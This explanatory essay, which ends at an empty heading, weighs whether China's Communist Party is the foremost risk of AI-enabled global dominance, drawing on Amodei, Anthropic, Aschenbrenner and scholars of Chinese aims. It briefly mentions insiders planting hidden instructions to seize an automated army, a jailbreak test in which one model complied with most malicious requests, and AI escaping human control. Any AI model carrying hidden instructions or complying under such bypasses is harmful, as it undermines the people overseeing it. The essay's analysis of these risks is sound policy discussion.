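# Is China's Party-State the Foremost Risk of AI-Enabled Global Dominance?

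## What are China's party-state and AI-enabled dominance?

The Chinese Communist Party has governed China since it founded the People's Republic in 1949. It has about 100 million members, roughly 7 percent of the population, and tolerates no rival for power. China is called a party-state because the Party directs the government, the courts, the army and, less completely, the economy. Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI), behind only their American competitors.

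Many American national-security writers, and some leaders of AI companies, fear that the Chinese Communist Party could use advanced AI to make its rule at home permanent and to dominate other countries. They are concerned about the state and its institutions, not the Chinese people, who do not choose their rulers in competitive elections and would be the first to live under such a system.

### The Party, the state and the army

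According to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, China has parallel Party and government hierarchies that run from Beijing down to small towns. At every level the Party's leader outranks the government's, so a provincial Party secretary stands above the governor and a city's Party secretary above its mayor. The Party claims this authority openly in its charter, the *Constitution of the Communist Party of China* (published in English by the Party journal Qiushi, 2023), which says the Party exercises "overall leadership over all areas of endeavor".

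| Body | What it does | Who sits on it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General secretary | Leads the Party and convenes the Politburo and its Standing Committee | Xi Jinping, since 2012 |
| Central Committee | Decides major national policies, on paper; meets at least once a year | 205 members |
| Politburo | Acts for the Central Committee between meetings | 23 members in April |
| Politburo Standing Committee | Takes the most important decisions; its members head the main parts of the system | 7 members |
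| Central Military Commission | Commands the armed forces | Xi and one general |
| State Council | Runs the government through 21 ministries | Premier Li Qiang, second in the Party's ranking |

The Central Committee seldom meets, so the Politburo and its Standing Committee exercise its powers for nearly all of the year. Article 17 of the Party's constitution forbids any leader to decide major matters alone. When one leader decides policy and appointments despite such a rule, the system is usually called personalist rule. How well that term fits China under Xi is disputed.

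Discussions of surveillance in China usually involve the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and the Ministry of State Security, which runs civilian intelligence. A Party commission oversees both ministries, the supreme court, and the state prosecutors, so Chinese judges and police ultimately answer to the same Party body. The Party also controls careers. Its Organization Department assigns people to posts across the party-state, and its discipline commission investigates members it suspects of corruption or other breaches.

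The Congressional Research Service notes that China's armed forces, including the People's Liberation Army (PLA), formally serve the Party and not the country. Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, and since 2023 he has purged most of its senior officers. By late October 2026, General Zhang Shengmin was its only other member, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

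The Party's hold on business is looser. Its constitution requires a Party organization in every workplace with three or more full members, including private firms. In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses and decides major issues. In a private one, the Party organization has the narrower role of carrying out Party policy, overseeing the firm's compliance with the law and leading the trade union. In some large manufacturers its officers are also senior managers, while in a small firm it may do little more than hold study sessions. The state can also take a "golden share", a small stake that carries special rights. China Observers, a European platform for research on China, calls such channels of influence opaque, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how independent a given company is. Under the Party's policy of military-civil fusion, the PLA also draws on civilian firms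 and universities.

### Regime security and the people a ruler needs

Regime security, as a policy aim, means keeping the Party in power at home. The aim is explicit: at its October 2026 meeting, the Central Committee adopted a resolution on Party discipline with the Party's "long-term governance capacity" in mind, ABC News reported.

Governments have always needed many people for this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that even dictators depend on a coalition of supporters who administer the state and prevent uprisings, and that those supporters can desert or overthrow them. A soldier may refuse to fire on a crowd, and an official may lose a file, warn a suspect or work slowly. Such resistance doesn't depend on a law or a constitution, so it restrains even rulers who face no other limits.

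Advanced AI might weaken that restraint. Surveillance is the easiest task to automate, since software can search more video and messages than any police force could. Armed drones and robots that obey every order could do some of the fighting, including against the ruler's own citizens. AI systems could also do the state's administrative work, from tax files to personnel decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that, although the loyalty of human supporters can fade, a regime could store a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep restocking its workforce from it.

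*2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, applies the same idea to China. It argues that a "dependence on human enforcers" has historically limited the reach of authoritarian rule and that powerful AI may end that dependence. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter controls on their access to chips. However, the general mechanism does not depend on Anthropic's word, and it is not specific to China. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could also turn a liberal democracy authoritarian or give a single company extreme power.

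To stop depending on millions of people, a ruler would need machines that could do physical work as well as desk work. The machines would also have to do what the ruler wanted, which no developer can yet reliably ensure. People would still have to build, update and guard them, so the ruler might end up depending on a few engineers instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that insiders using hidden instructions, or foreign hackers, could seize control of an automated army.

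### Regional dominance, global dominance and decisive AI

A regime can be secure at home without dominating other countries, as North Korea's ruling family has been for three generations, so power over other countries needs separate terms. Regional dominance is a state's ability to impose its will on its neighbors, which for China means mainly those in East Asia. Global dominance is the ability to do so to every other state, including other great powers.

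If China took control of Taiwan and the South China Sea, it would have regional dominance but still fall well short of global dominance. The Party's constitution lists "reunification" with Taiwan among its historic tasks. Taiwan would lose its elected government, and Vietnam and the Philippines would sail and fish on Beijing's terms. This would be a catastrophe for the people of Taiwan and a huge change in world politics. But the United States could still refuse a Chinese demand about its trade policy or its alliances in Europe, and India could refuse one about its border with China, because both have nuclear weapons and large economies that China cannot shut down. China would therefore not dominate even all of its neighbors. Control of Taiwan might help China toward global dominance, because the island makes most of the world's most advanced chips, but that claim needs a separate argument.

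The usual argument for the further step relies on decisive AI, meaning AI so far ahead of rivals' that its owner could overpower them or make their resistance useless. Nobody has built decisive AI, and accounts of what it would consist of are speculative. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss several possibilities, including missile defenses good enough to let a country launch a nuclear first strike without fearing retaliation, and an economy that outgrows all the others. They think a country much more powerful than the rest of the world combined could become a de facto world government. Decisive AI is a far higher bar than frontier AI, which means the most capable models at a given time. American companies have the frontier models today, but the United States still cannot dictate terms to Beijing.

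A modest lead might grow into a decisive one through AI research feedback, in which AI speeds up the making of better AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate how leads can grow with a toy calculation about economies. Suppose that two economies follow the same curve, E(t) = e^(tⁿ), and that one of them is further along it by an amount c. The leader is then larger than the follower by a factor of

e^((t + c)ⁿ − tⁿ).

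With n = 2 and c = 1, the leader is about 20 times larger at t = 1 and about 150 times larger at t = 2, although both are on the same path. With n = 1, ordinary exponential growth, the factor stays at e, or about 2.7. The factor grows only because the calculation assumes that the growth rate itself keeps rising, and it doesn't show whether AI progress will behave that way. Anthropic does expect AI to help build its successors, but it expects a continuing contest for advantage rather than a race with a finish line.

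### Compute, open weights and distillation

An AI model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set by training the model on data. Compute is the processing power of the chips that train and run models. Analysts often add up different kinds of chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. For over a decade, more compute has meant more capable models. Companies also need compute after training to answer customers' requests, so a country short of chips has to choose between building better models and using the ones it has. The United States and its allies have therefore imposed export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips, the machines that make them and, since November 2026, rented compute abroad.

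Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and have users send requests to it, which is called a closed model, while others release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that the largest open-weight model as of July 2026 was Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, with 2.8 trillion parameters. A developer cannot recall weights once people have copied them, and users can remove any safeguards it built in.

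In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. The weaker model acquires some of the stronger one's abilities, and the developer never needs to see the stronger model's weights. Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of "large-scale distillation attacks" on American models and regards these as one reason those developers have stayed close to their American competitors.

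Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy or an army. Anthropic considers it less important than raw capability but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster and more widely.

### The position in December 2026

American companies have the strongest models. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. The capability lag, or how long the best Chinese models trail the best American ones, averaged seven months in data through about the start of 2026, and ranged from four to 14 months.

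The best open-weight models are Chinese, but they are some months behind closed models. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, similar to the difference in ability between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies by test. On cyber skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind as of October. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with secret ones. The longer figure is probably the better guide to general ability, because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. The most recent press estimate is close to that figure. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*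 in late November that the lag could reach nine months, and listed export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers.

These figures cover only the models that outsiders can test. Anthropic observed in May that Chinese developers seemed to be keeping their best models closed. If so, open-weight releases understate how capable China's best models are. American companies hold models back too. In April, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners.

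China has a larger field of AI developers than the United States. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American companies at the frontier with a changing group of dozens in China.

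## Who argues that China is the foremost risk, and how does the argument run?

Years before Chinese models came within months of the frontier, American officials were warning that China might overtake the United States in AI. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose members included technology executives, security professionals and academics, published its final report in 2021. The commission wrote that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to become the world's AI leader within a decade, according to ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation*. Losing the lead in a technology is a much smaller harm than being dominated by another country, so the warning needed a further argument to connect the two.

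In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI much smarter than any human could compress decades of military research into a few years. His example was the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced beat it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in such AI could be equally decisive, and that even a few months might be enough. He believed China could gain such a lead by building power plants and computing clusters faster than the United States and by stealing algorithms or finished models from poorly guarded American companies.

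The Gulf War shows what a large gap in weapons can do, but not how fast a lead in research becomes a lead in weapons, because the coalition had spent decades building and training with its equipment. Aschenbrenner also acknowledged, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP." He inferred the danger from the Party's record, including the mass detention of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region, and the suppression of Hong Kong's freedoms.

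Other writers have been surer of the Party's intentions. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote at around the same time that America had never faced an opponent with both "the will and the means" to remake the world. He argued that the Soviet Union had the will at times but never the economy or the technology. He regards the treatment of the Uyghurs as a foretaste of what Beijing plans for everyone else. Most of his evidence concerns the means, such as camera networks, drone programs and research spending. Fox News' *Former CIA operative says US will 'lose everything'* reported that the Center for Security Policy, another conservative think tank, called China the "sole" threat to American dominance in AI and predicted that the race would be decided within five years.

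In Congress the concern crosses party lines. All 12 members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, approved its *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025). According to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025), they wrote that whoever leads in quantum technology and AI will control the encryption of the digital economy. By 2026 the commission and several congressional committees were concerned with more than the best models. They were also examining the whole "AI stack", the layers of technology from chipmaking machines to finished applications. The commission gave a chapter of its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) to China's bid to control that stack. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party similarly wrote that "Beijing wants control of the full AI stack, not just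 competitive applications", as quoted in *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial-scale fraud* (2026). In a joint report published on November 20 by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen of two House committees described China's open-weight models as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. They compared the models with the cheap Huawei equipment that American phone carriers bought and later had to remove.

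This agreement is evidence that American politicians widely share the worry, but it is weaker evidence that China is the *foremost* risk. The commission's mandate is to study the security effects of economic ties with China, so its members had no reason to ask whether another holder of advanced AI might be more dangerous.

### Amodei's ranking of four actors

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did ask that question in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" with, say, 50 million AI workers, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and ten times as fast as a human. He thinks such AI could be only a year or two away, though it might take considerably longer.

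One of Amodei's five main worries is that an existing government or company will use such AI to seize power. He shares the worry that a ruler would no longer need human enforcers at home. Countries without comparable AI would also struggle to defend themselves against a country that had it, a contest he compares to a war between humans and mice. He fears that a state with both advantages could establish a worldwide totalitarian dictatorship.

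Amodei describes four tools that could give China's party-state global dominance. The first is autonomous weapons. Millions or billions of armed drones controlled by AI could defeat a foreign army and also follow every citizen at home. The second is AI surveillance, which could break into computer systems, read the world's messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. The third is propaganda. A personal AI agent that had learned about someone over years could shape that person's opinions far more effectively than a social media feed can. The fourth is strategic advice from what Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck", an AI that could plan diplomacy, war and research for a ruler and work out how best to use the other tools.

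Amodei considers it illegitimate for any government to aim mass surveillance or mass propaganda at its own people. He is more accepting of autonomous weapons and strategic advice from AI, because democracies may need them for defense. Admiral Sam Paparo, who leads US forces in the Pacific, told senators in April that he thought China's military, too, valued AI for strategic decisions, as well as for finding targets, according to The Washington Times (2026).

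In order of severity, the actors that worry Amodei are:

1. the Chinese Communist Party
2. democracies that are competitive in AI
3. non-democratic countries that host large datacenters
4. AI companies, including his own

Amodei ranks actors by their access to AI, existing political power and history of repression. The United States has better AI than China and at least as much power, so the first two criteria alone would not put the Chinese Communist Party first. He puts it first because, in his view, no country but China combines such strong AI with autocratic rule and a working system of high-tech surveillance. Democracies come second because AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around the safeguards that normally keep its army and spies from turning on its own citizens. Countries that merely host datacenters could seize them and run the models inside, but they could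 not develop better models. AI companies have the expertise and the users but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

Amodei is ranking the people and institutions that might misuse AI. He treats AI systems that escape human control as a separate danger, so he has not claimed that the Party is the greatest AI risk of all. He also gives no probabilities, and writes that nothing in the essay is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood". He says much more about what the Party could do than about what it wants to do abroad. He mentions its exports of surveillance technology and the propaganda it is believed to spread through TikTok, but neither is close to an attempt to rule other countries.

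### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Four months later, Anthropic turned the worry into a policy argument in *2028*. Its reasons for singling out the Party resemble Amodei's: the Party runs the largest authoritarian state on Earth, and China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, talented companies pursuing frontier AI. Anthropic adds that an army can deploy a new AI capability within weeks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model can find and combine software flaws without human help. Had a Chinese company built such a model first, *2028* argues, the Party could have used it to push further into critical American infrastructure.

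Anthropic also raises a separate concern about safety. It expects that in a close race, companies would cut back on testing and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It also considers Chinese developers less careful. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models it tested. These figures are relevant to accidents and criminal misuse, but they are little evidence of whether the Party would use AI to dominate anyone.

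Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts: the intelligence of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution around the world, and each country's political stability while AI transforms its economy. It then sets the last front aside and describes two possible versions of 2028.

| | Commanding American lead | Neck-and-neck race |
|---|---|---|
| How it comes about | Washington tightens export controls and disrupts distillation | Smuggling, rented compute and distillation continue, and Washington loosens its controls |
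| Chinese models | 12 to 24 months behind, and slipping further | A few months behind |
| Adoption | The strongest models transform American industry and science | China puts slightly weaker models to use faster, in its economy and its army |
| Cyber operations | Defenders reduce China's footholds in American networks | PLA hackers gain access to infrastructure in most countries |
| World market | Chinese companies sell mainly to a few autocracies | Huawei and Alibaba datacenters spread, especially in poorer countries |

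In the first scenario, China takes until 2029 or 2030 to match a model that American companies release in 2028. Anthropic expects such a lead to reinforce itself. Allies would align with the country that has the best AI, their business would strengthen its companies, and Washington would gain leverage over Beijing, including on AI safety. To secure that lead, Anthropic wants the US government to deter distillation, promote American AI abroad and close gaps in the export controls, which as of May did not cover rented compute.

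The second scenario is bad for the United States, but it falls well short of Chinese global dominance. American models are still slightly better. China has gained influence in many markets and the ability to disrupt other countries' infrastructure, and the balance of power is moving its way. The blog post that introduces the paper goes further than the scenario, describing Chinese companies as "catching up to the frontier and even overtaking America", but the paper never explains how they would overtake.

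Anthropic also attributes nearly all the difference between the two futures to decisions in Washington. It gives little weight to the possibility that China stays close despite tighter controls, or falls far behind without them.

### Fear of a Chinese lead and fear of parity

The difference between Anthropic's blog post and its paper matters because a Chinese lead and Chinese parity are different dangers. The Center for Security Policy fears a lead. *Promethean Rivalry*, published in April 2025 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that even near-equal capabilities would be hazardous. Two rivals unable to cooperate, it says, would drag each other into a race to the bottom in areas such as autonomous weapons and human genetic engineering. It recommends that the United States extend its lead as far as possible.

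Several authors see danger both in one side gaining a lead and in rivals staying close, for different reasons. Aschenbrenner thought that a Chinese lead could mean conquest and that a tight race could lead to an accidental catastrophe. In his view, American developers could pause for six months to make their systems safe if they led by two years, but not if they led by only two months. Amodei fears that a leader's advantage could grow until no one else can catch up, but he thinks a balance of power would also be dangerous because the world might split into blocs whose rulers could each repress their own people indefinitely.

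Daniel Remler, also of CNAS, rejects the comparison altogether. In *Red Lines* (2026), he argues that a Chinese system able to run a cyber campaign by itself threatens Americans whether or not an American system is better. He thinks policy based on rankings makes officials complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

The same evidence can therefore reassure one author and alarm another. Chinese models are several months behind the frontier. That is some comfort to anyone who fears a Chinese lead, but for someone who fears parity, the gap may already be too small. For Remler, the size of the gap hardly matters. Yet only a very large lead could give China decisive AI. Parity could still bring permanent repression inside China, more hacking and a reckless arms race. Those would be grave harms, but proving them would not prove that China could impose its will on the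 United States or India.

### The argument in six premises

No author sets out the whole argument in order, but most who make it rely on some version of the six premises below. Together, the first five would establish that China could use AI to dominate the world and would try to. If only the premise about power abroad failed, the Party might still make its rule at home permanent and perhaps achieve regional dominance. The sixth premise is that China is the *foremost* risk. Because this is a comparison, it could be true even if Chinese global dominance were unlikely, as long as dominance by any other actor were even less likely.

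1. **The Party is willing to dominate other countries.** Remler makes the most developed case for this. He argues that the Party's declared core interests of sovereignty, security and development are unlimited in scope and "inescapably global". For example, sovereignty over Taiwan requires the ability to defeat an American intervention, and he believes the Party's security cannot coexist with an American-led world order. The difficulty is that a party concerned only with its own survival would do many of the same things. Defenders of the premise need speeches, plans, spending or conduct that make sense only if China's leaders want to impose their will on other great powers. Evidence that their aims stop at regime security and control of nearby territory would refute it, as would a record of passing up good opportunities to coerce distant countries.

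2. **It has the apparatus.** China plainly has cameras, databases and police who use them. What needs showing is that AI makes this machinery more effective or lets fewer people run it, and that some of it would work on people outside China, who do not carry Chinese identity cards or answer to Chinese police. The premise would fail if the systems turned out to be unreliable and badly connected, or if they needed as many officials as before.

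3. **Nobody at home can stop it.** According to Remler, no Chinese company has the legal basis or the political space to refuse the Party, and a 2017 law obliges every organization and citizen to assist state intelligence work. A law on the books is weaker evidence than a record of what happened when companies, officers or officials resisted. If some of them refused an important order about AI and prevailed, the premise would be in trouble. Quiet obstruction would count too, and Remler himself accepts that "practical friction" slows the army's adoption of civilian technology. It also matters who gives the orders, since a single leader and a divided committee might use the same AI very differently.

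4. **It can reach or approach the frontier.** On most measures China has already approached it. Reaching it, or passing it, is a much stronger claim and needs a believable route, such as enough Chinese-made chips, stolen model weights or a breakthrough that makes compute less important. A capability lag that kept growing for several years would count heavily against the stronger claim. So would evidence that Chinese companies can train good models but lack the chips to run them in large numbers.

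5. **A lead would carry abroad.** Here the argument needs a mechanism by which better AI makes a nuclear-armed country give in, and the mechanism has to work before rivals catch up. Defenders would have to show, for instance, that AI could disable another country's nuclear forces or let one economy outgrow all the others. If countries with slightly weaker AI could still protect themselves, the premise would fail. Nuclear history is a warning against assuming too much: as CNAS notes, America's decisive advantage over the Soviet Union was short-lived and gave way to decades of stalemate.

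6. **No other actor combines all these.** To establish this, the same tests have to apply to the US government, other states, AI companies and any small group that might take control of one of them. An actor with a milder record but far better AI could turn out to be more dangerous than China. The Center for Security Policy skips the comparison by treating American dominance in AI as the thing to protect. Amodei does compare, but his ranking depends on how much weight autocracy and past repression deserve against a lead in the technology itself.

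## Does the Party want global hegemony or its own survival?

Scholars who have read the same speeches by Xi Jinping disagree about whether the Party wants to dominate other countries. Some believe it has a long-running strategy to displace the United States as the world's leading power. Others think it wants little more than safety at home, economic growth and the territory it already claims. A middle position is that a regime concerned mainly with its own safety can still reshape the world around it.

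Most of these scholars write about hegemony, the position of a leading state that sets rules other states usually follow. Hegemony requires less power than global dominance. The United States has been a hegemon for decades, yet it cannot impose its will on China or Russia. So evidence that the Party wants to take America's place would not by itself show that it wants to dictate to every other great power.

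### Doshi's case for displacement

In *The long game*, Rush Doshi (2021) argued that China has been trying to displace the American-led order since the end of the Cold War. He later worked on China policy in Joe Biden's White House. His evidence comes largely from a database of Party documents, including memoirs, biographies and daily records of senior officials, which he collected from libraries, Chinese online shops, and bookstores in Taiwan and Hong Kong. No single document contains the whole strategy, so Doshi pieces it together from statements that the Party ranks. A "line" outranks a "guideline", which outranks a "policy". He treats these statements as records of what the leadership has agreed on, and he follows how they change.

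He also checks the texts against what China did. Mastro (2022) explains in her review, *China's Grand Strategy*, that he looks for the same strategy in texts, national security institutions and behavior, especially behavior that would otherwise be puzzling.

According to Doshi, a hegemon controls other states by coercing them, rewarding them or persuading them that it has a right to lead. A rising state first weakens the hegemon's hold over it, which he calls blunting. It then builds its own forms of control over its neighbors, and finally does both worldwide. China's leaders move to a new stage when they change their minds about how powerful and threatening the United States is.

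| Period | Strategy | What changed the leaders' minds | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989–2008 | Blunt American power in Asia | The Tiananmen Square protests, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse | Missiles, mines and submarines to keep the US Navy away; membership of regional bodies |
| 2008–2016 | Build Chinese power in Asia | The global financial crisis | Aircraft carriers; a new Asian investment bank; the Belt and Road program of infrastructure abroad |
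| Since 2017 | Expand worldwide | Britain's vote to leave the European Union, Donald Trump's election and, later, the pandemic | Plans for distant military bases, leadership of international institutions and an edge in AI |

Doshi describes what success for China might look like by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. American troops would have left Japan and South Korea, Beijing would rule Taiwan, and China's neighbors would defer to it. Farther away, China would have "partial hegemony" over much of the developing world, and this might gradually spread to industrialized countries. The world would be much less free, but this would still fall short of global dominance, because a nuclear-armed United States could refuse Chinese demands.

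Mastro finds Doshi's account of 1989 to 2016 well argued but calls the global stage "contestable". China was founding its own institutions well before 2008, including a security organization with Russia and Central Asian states in 2001 and forums with African and Arab countries. Doshi argues in the book that these bodies were looser than the later ones. Mastro also points out that Doshi does not show China's leaders planned the whole sequence. In her reading, they wanted China to have "the power to decide how it wants to use its power". That is less sinister than a plan to displace America, but not very reassuring, because leaders who gather power without a settled purpose can choose one later.

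### The case for limited aims

Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) made the main challenge to Doshi in *What Does China Want?*, published in the journal *International Security*. They used software to analyze hundreds of Xi's speeches and about 12,000 articles from the Party newspaper *People's Daily*, focusing on three phrases.

The word "struggle" (*douzheng*) overwhelmingly refers to problems at home, such as corruption and poverty, although it sounds like a call to fight foreign enemies. This finding comes from a paper as described in a reader's review published by Sinica, a podcast about China.

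People who think China wants to take over from America often quote the phrase "the rise of the East, the decline of the West." Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) report in a companion essay, *What China Doesn't Want*, that it appeared in only 32 People's Daily articles. They think Xi uses it to describe a trend, and mostly to argue for a stronger state at home. In a 2023 internal speech, he used it to praise China's domestic policies as a model for growth in poorer countries, while insisting that China could not export the model.

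The remaining phrase is a denial that says China has "no intention to replace the United States". The paper notes that Xi often says this right after the line about East and West, and that people who quote that line tend to leave out the denial. The paper takes the denial seriously because it matches everything else reviewed. Xi referred to the United States in 176 speeches between 2012 and 2024, and their dominant theme was cooperation. A close reading of 290 speeches by Xi and two of his foreign ministers also found no stated wish to be a hegemon that sets the world's rules alone.

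Their case also rests on China's territorial record. The Qing dynasty, which ruled until 1912, held 13 million square kilometers at its height. China today has about 9.4 million and does not demand the rest back from Mongolia, Russia or Central Asia. In the 1960s it gave North Korea the peak of Mount Baekdu and more than 500 square kilometers nearby, and in 1999 and 2000 it signed treaties fixing its borders with Vietnam.

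Kang and colleagues conclude that China's aims are "unambiguous, enduring, and limited" and that it is a status quo power, one broadly content with the existing international order. They accept that China bullies its neighbors but deny that it wants to conquer countries it does not already claim.

China's aims could be limited and still lead to a terrible war. The paper counts Taiwan among the places that other governments have agreed, at least diplomatically, are Chinese, so an invasion of this self-governing island of 23 million people would be consistent with its conclusion that China's aims are limited.

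### The exchange of 2026

*Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026), in the Summer 2026 issue of *International Security*, contains four critical letters and a reply. The letters are by Doshi, by Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall together, by Jamie Gruffydd-Jones, and by Arash Heydarian Pashakhanlou.

Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, welcomes the article as a challenge to the consensus but objects that its data show only "what China says it wants". The article argues that official statements at least show what the Party wants its own people to believe. Gruffydd-Jones answers that this isn't the same as what the Party believes.

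Ghiselli and Hall object to counting words. Chinese officials usually attack the United States through euphemisms, so a search for its name misses much of the hostility. China's 2025 white paper on national security, for example, complains that "some countries" have waged tariff, technology and public opinion wars against China. Scobell and He (2026), in *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong*, are certain that this means the United States. Such euphemisms are a serious problem for the finding about the 176 speeches. Xi probably names the United States most often on diplomatic occasions, when he has reason to be polite.

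In Pearls and Irritations' *We want to know what China wants*, Minran Liu, a lecturer at the University of Queensland, summarizes Doshi's objection that the other side selects evidence in a way that makes it easy to mistake a lack of evidence for proof that something doesn't exist. The two sides also weigh documents differently. Doshi thinks one authoritative Party guideline can matter more than a thousand newspaper articles, and a rare phrase may be important because of who used it and where.

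According to another passage in the letters, China has acted more often and taken bigger risks as its capabilities have grown, even if its goals have stayed the same, and the article includes too little about China's clashes with its neighbors.

Kang, Wong and Chan defend using public statements as evidence, arguing in their companion essay that governments take great care in explaining their goals and that even exaggerated propaganda contains clues to what leaders think. But they had conceded in the original article that nobody can know whether the stated goals are "empty rhetoric". The criticisms therefore weaken the claim that China's aims are limited more than they weaken the narrower finding that some popular quotations are poor evidence of a plan for hegemony. That finding still matters because people in Washington had been relying on those quotations.

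### Defensive expansion

The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argues instead, in her 2019 essay "A World Safe for Autocracy", that the Party's foreign policy serves mainly to keep it in power, according to Kuo's podcast episode *What Does China Want?* (2025). She says the Party wants a world more comfortable for its own kind of government, which does not require turning other countries into copies of China. Much of what it does abroad, in her account, is meant to weaken foreign pressure over democracy and human rights.

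In *The Ideology Trap*, Jo and Weiss (2026) separate two questions that Cold War comparisons tend to blur together, which are whether a state thinks its ideology is right for everyone and how widely it tries to spread that ideology. A government can change how widely it tries to spread its ideology without changing its beliefs. Jo and Weiss compare China with the Soviet Union and conclude that the analogy is misleading.

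A regime can help other authoritarian rulers without trying to convert anyone. Kardon (2025), in *Security without Exclusivity*, finds that the United States mostly helps its partners deter foreign attack, while China mostly helps its partners control their own territory and people. That often means protecting a government's hold on power.

Scobell and He argue that China's leaders act out of fear because they believe the United States wants to break up their country and end Party rule. The 2025 white paper calls "political security", meaning the Party's authority, the core of national security. Scobell and He see no "comprehensive game plan for world domination", but think the resulting threat to American interests is real. The fear is also widespread among the Chinese public. In a 2024 survey by Tsinghua University in Beijing, 87.5 percent of Chinese respondents said the United States wanted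 to contain China's development, and almost half thought it was trying to subvert the political system. The Party controls what most of these people read, so their answers may partly reflect the Party's messaging.

*The Defensive Aggressor* (Chan, 2026) is the clearest recent statement of the position. Chan, who also co-wrote the limited-aims study, argues that the Party's goals have hardly changed since 1949 but that its search for stability now frightens other countries. In one of her examples, American pressure had pushed a Hong Kong company out of key ports at the Panama Canal, and the shipping companies Maersk and MSC temporarily took them over. Beijing summoned executives from both. Chan thinks China saw the summons as a way to protect its trade routes, while other countries saw it as coercion.

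It is hard to know where defensive expansion stops. Defending the Party once meant defending China's borders and putting down unrest. But millions of Chinese citizens now live, work or travel abroad, and the economy depends on imported oil and foreign customers, so a dispute over a port in Central America can look like a threat to stability at home. Remler starts from a similar observation and concludes that the Party cannot be secure in an American-led order, though Chan does not go that far.

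### From words to aims

Chinese has no articles, so translators had to choose whether Xi told the Party's 2017 congress that China would become "a" or "the" global leader in national strength and influence. *Inflating China's Threat Risks Disaster for the United States* (2022), published by the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, suggests that US Secretary of State Antony Blinken was probably relying on the stronger translation when he spoke of China's worldwide ambitions. The institute considers that translation unjustified.

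Even the Party's clear statements may be propaganda. Pekingnology, the newsletter that published *What Does China Want?*, argues that they still have value, because a Party that teaches 1.4 billion people that China will never seek hegemony will suffer politically if it visibly does so. This is probably partly right, but a government that controls schools and newspapers can limit the damage. After defending its strict Covid controls for almost three years, the Party abandoned them within weeks in late 2022. It could also describe almost any use of force as self-defense.

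The possibility that the Party is hiding its aims is harder to address. A reader replied to Pekingnology that rising powers rarely announce that they want hegemony. Imperial Japan, for instance, spoke of a "co-prosperity sphere" that would free Asia from the West. A denial is informative only if a government that wants hegemony is less likely to make it than one that doesn't. Suppose that a Party seeking hegemony would deny it nine times out of ten, and a Party not seeking it would deny it every time. After a denial, someone who started with even odds should put the odds at only 10 to 9 that the Party does not seek hegemony.

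Doshi's sources partly avoid this problem, because officials' memoirs and daily records describe discussions that were not public at the time. They are still selective, though, because the Party decides what its officials may publish. His critics fairly object that if peaceful statements are dismissed as lies and hostile ones accepted as sincere, no speech could ever count against the displacement thesis. In Pearls and Irritations, Liu asks people who believe that China wants to dominate the world what evidence would change their minds. He also doubts that China's leaders have a finished plan, because intentions change with opportunities and with what other countries do.

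Actions that involve sacrifice are better evidence of a state's aims than speeches. China gave up land in its border settlements, so they do count in favor of limited aims. However, they show what a much weaker China was willing to give up. The concessions to North Korea date from the early 1960s and the treaties with Vietnam from around 2000, when China's economy was less than a tenth of its present size.

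### Do aims grow with power?

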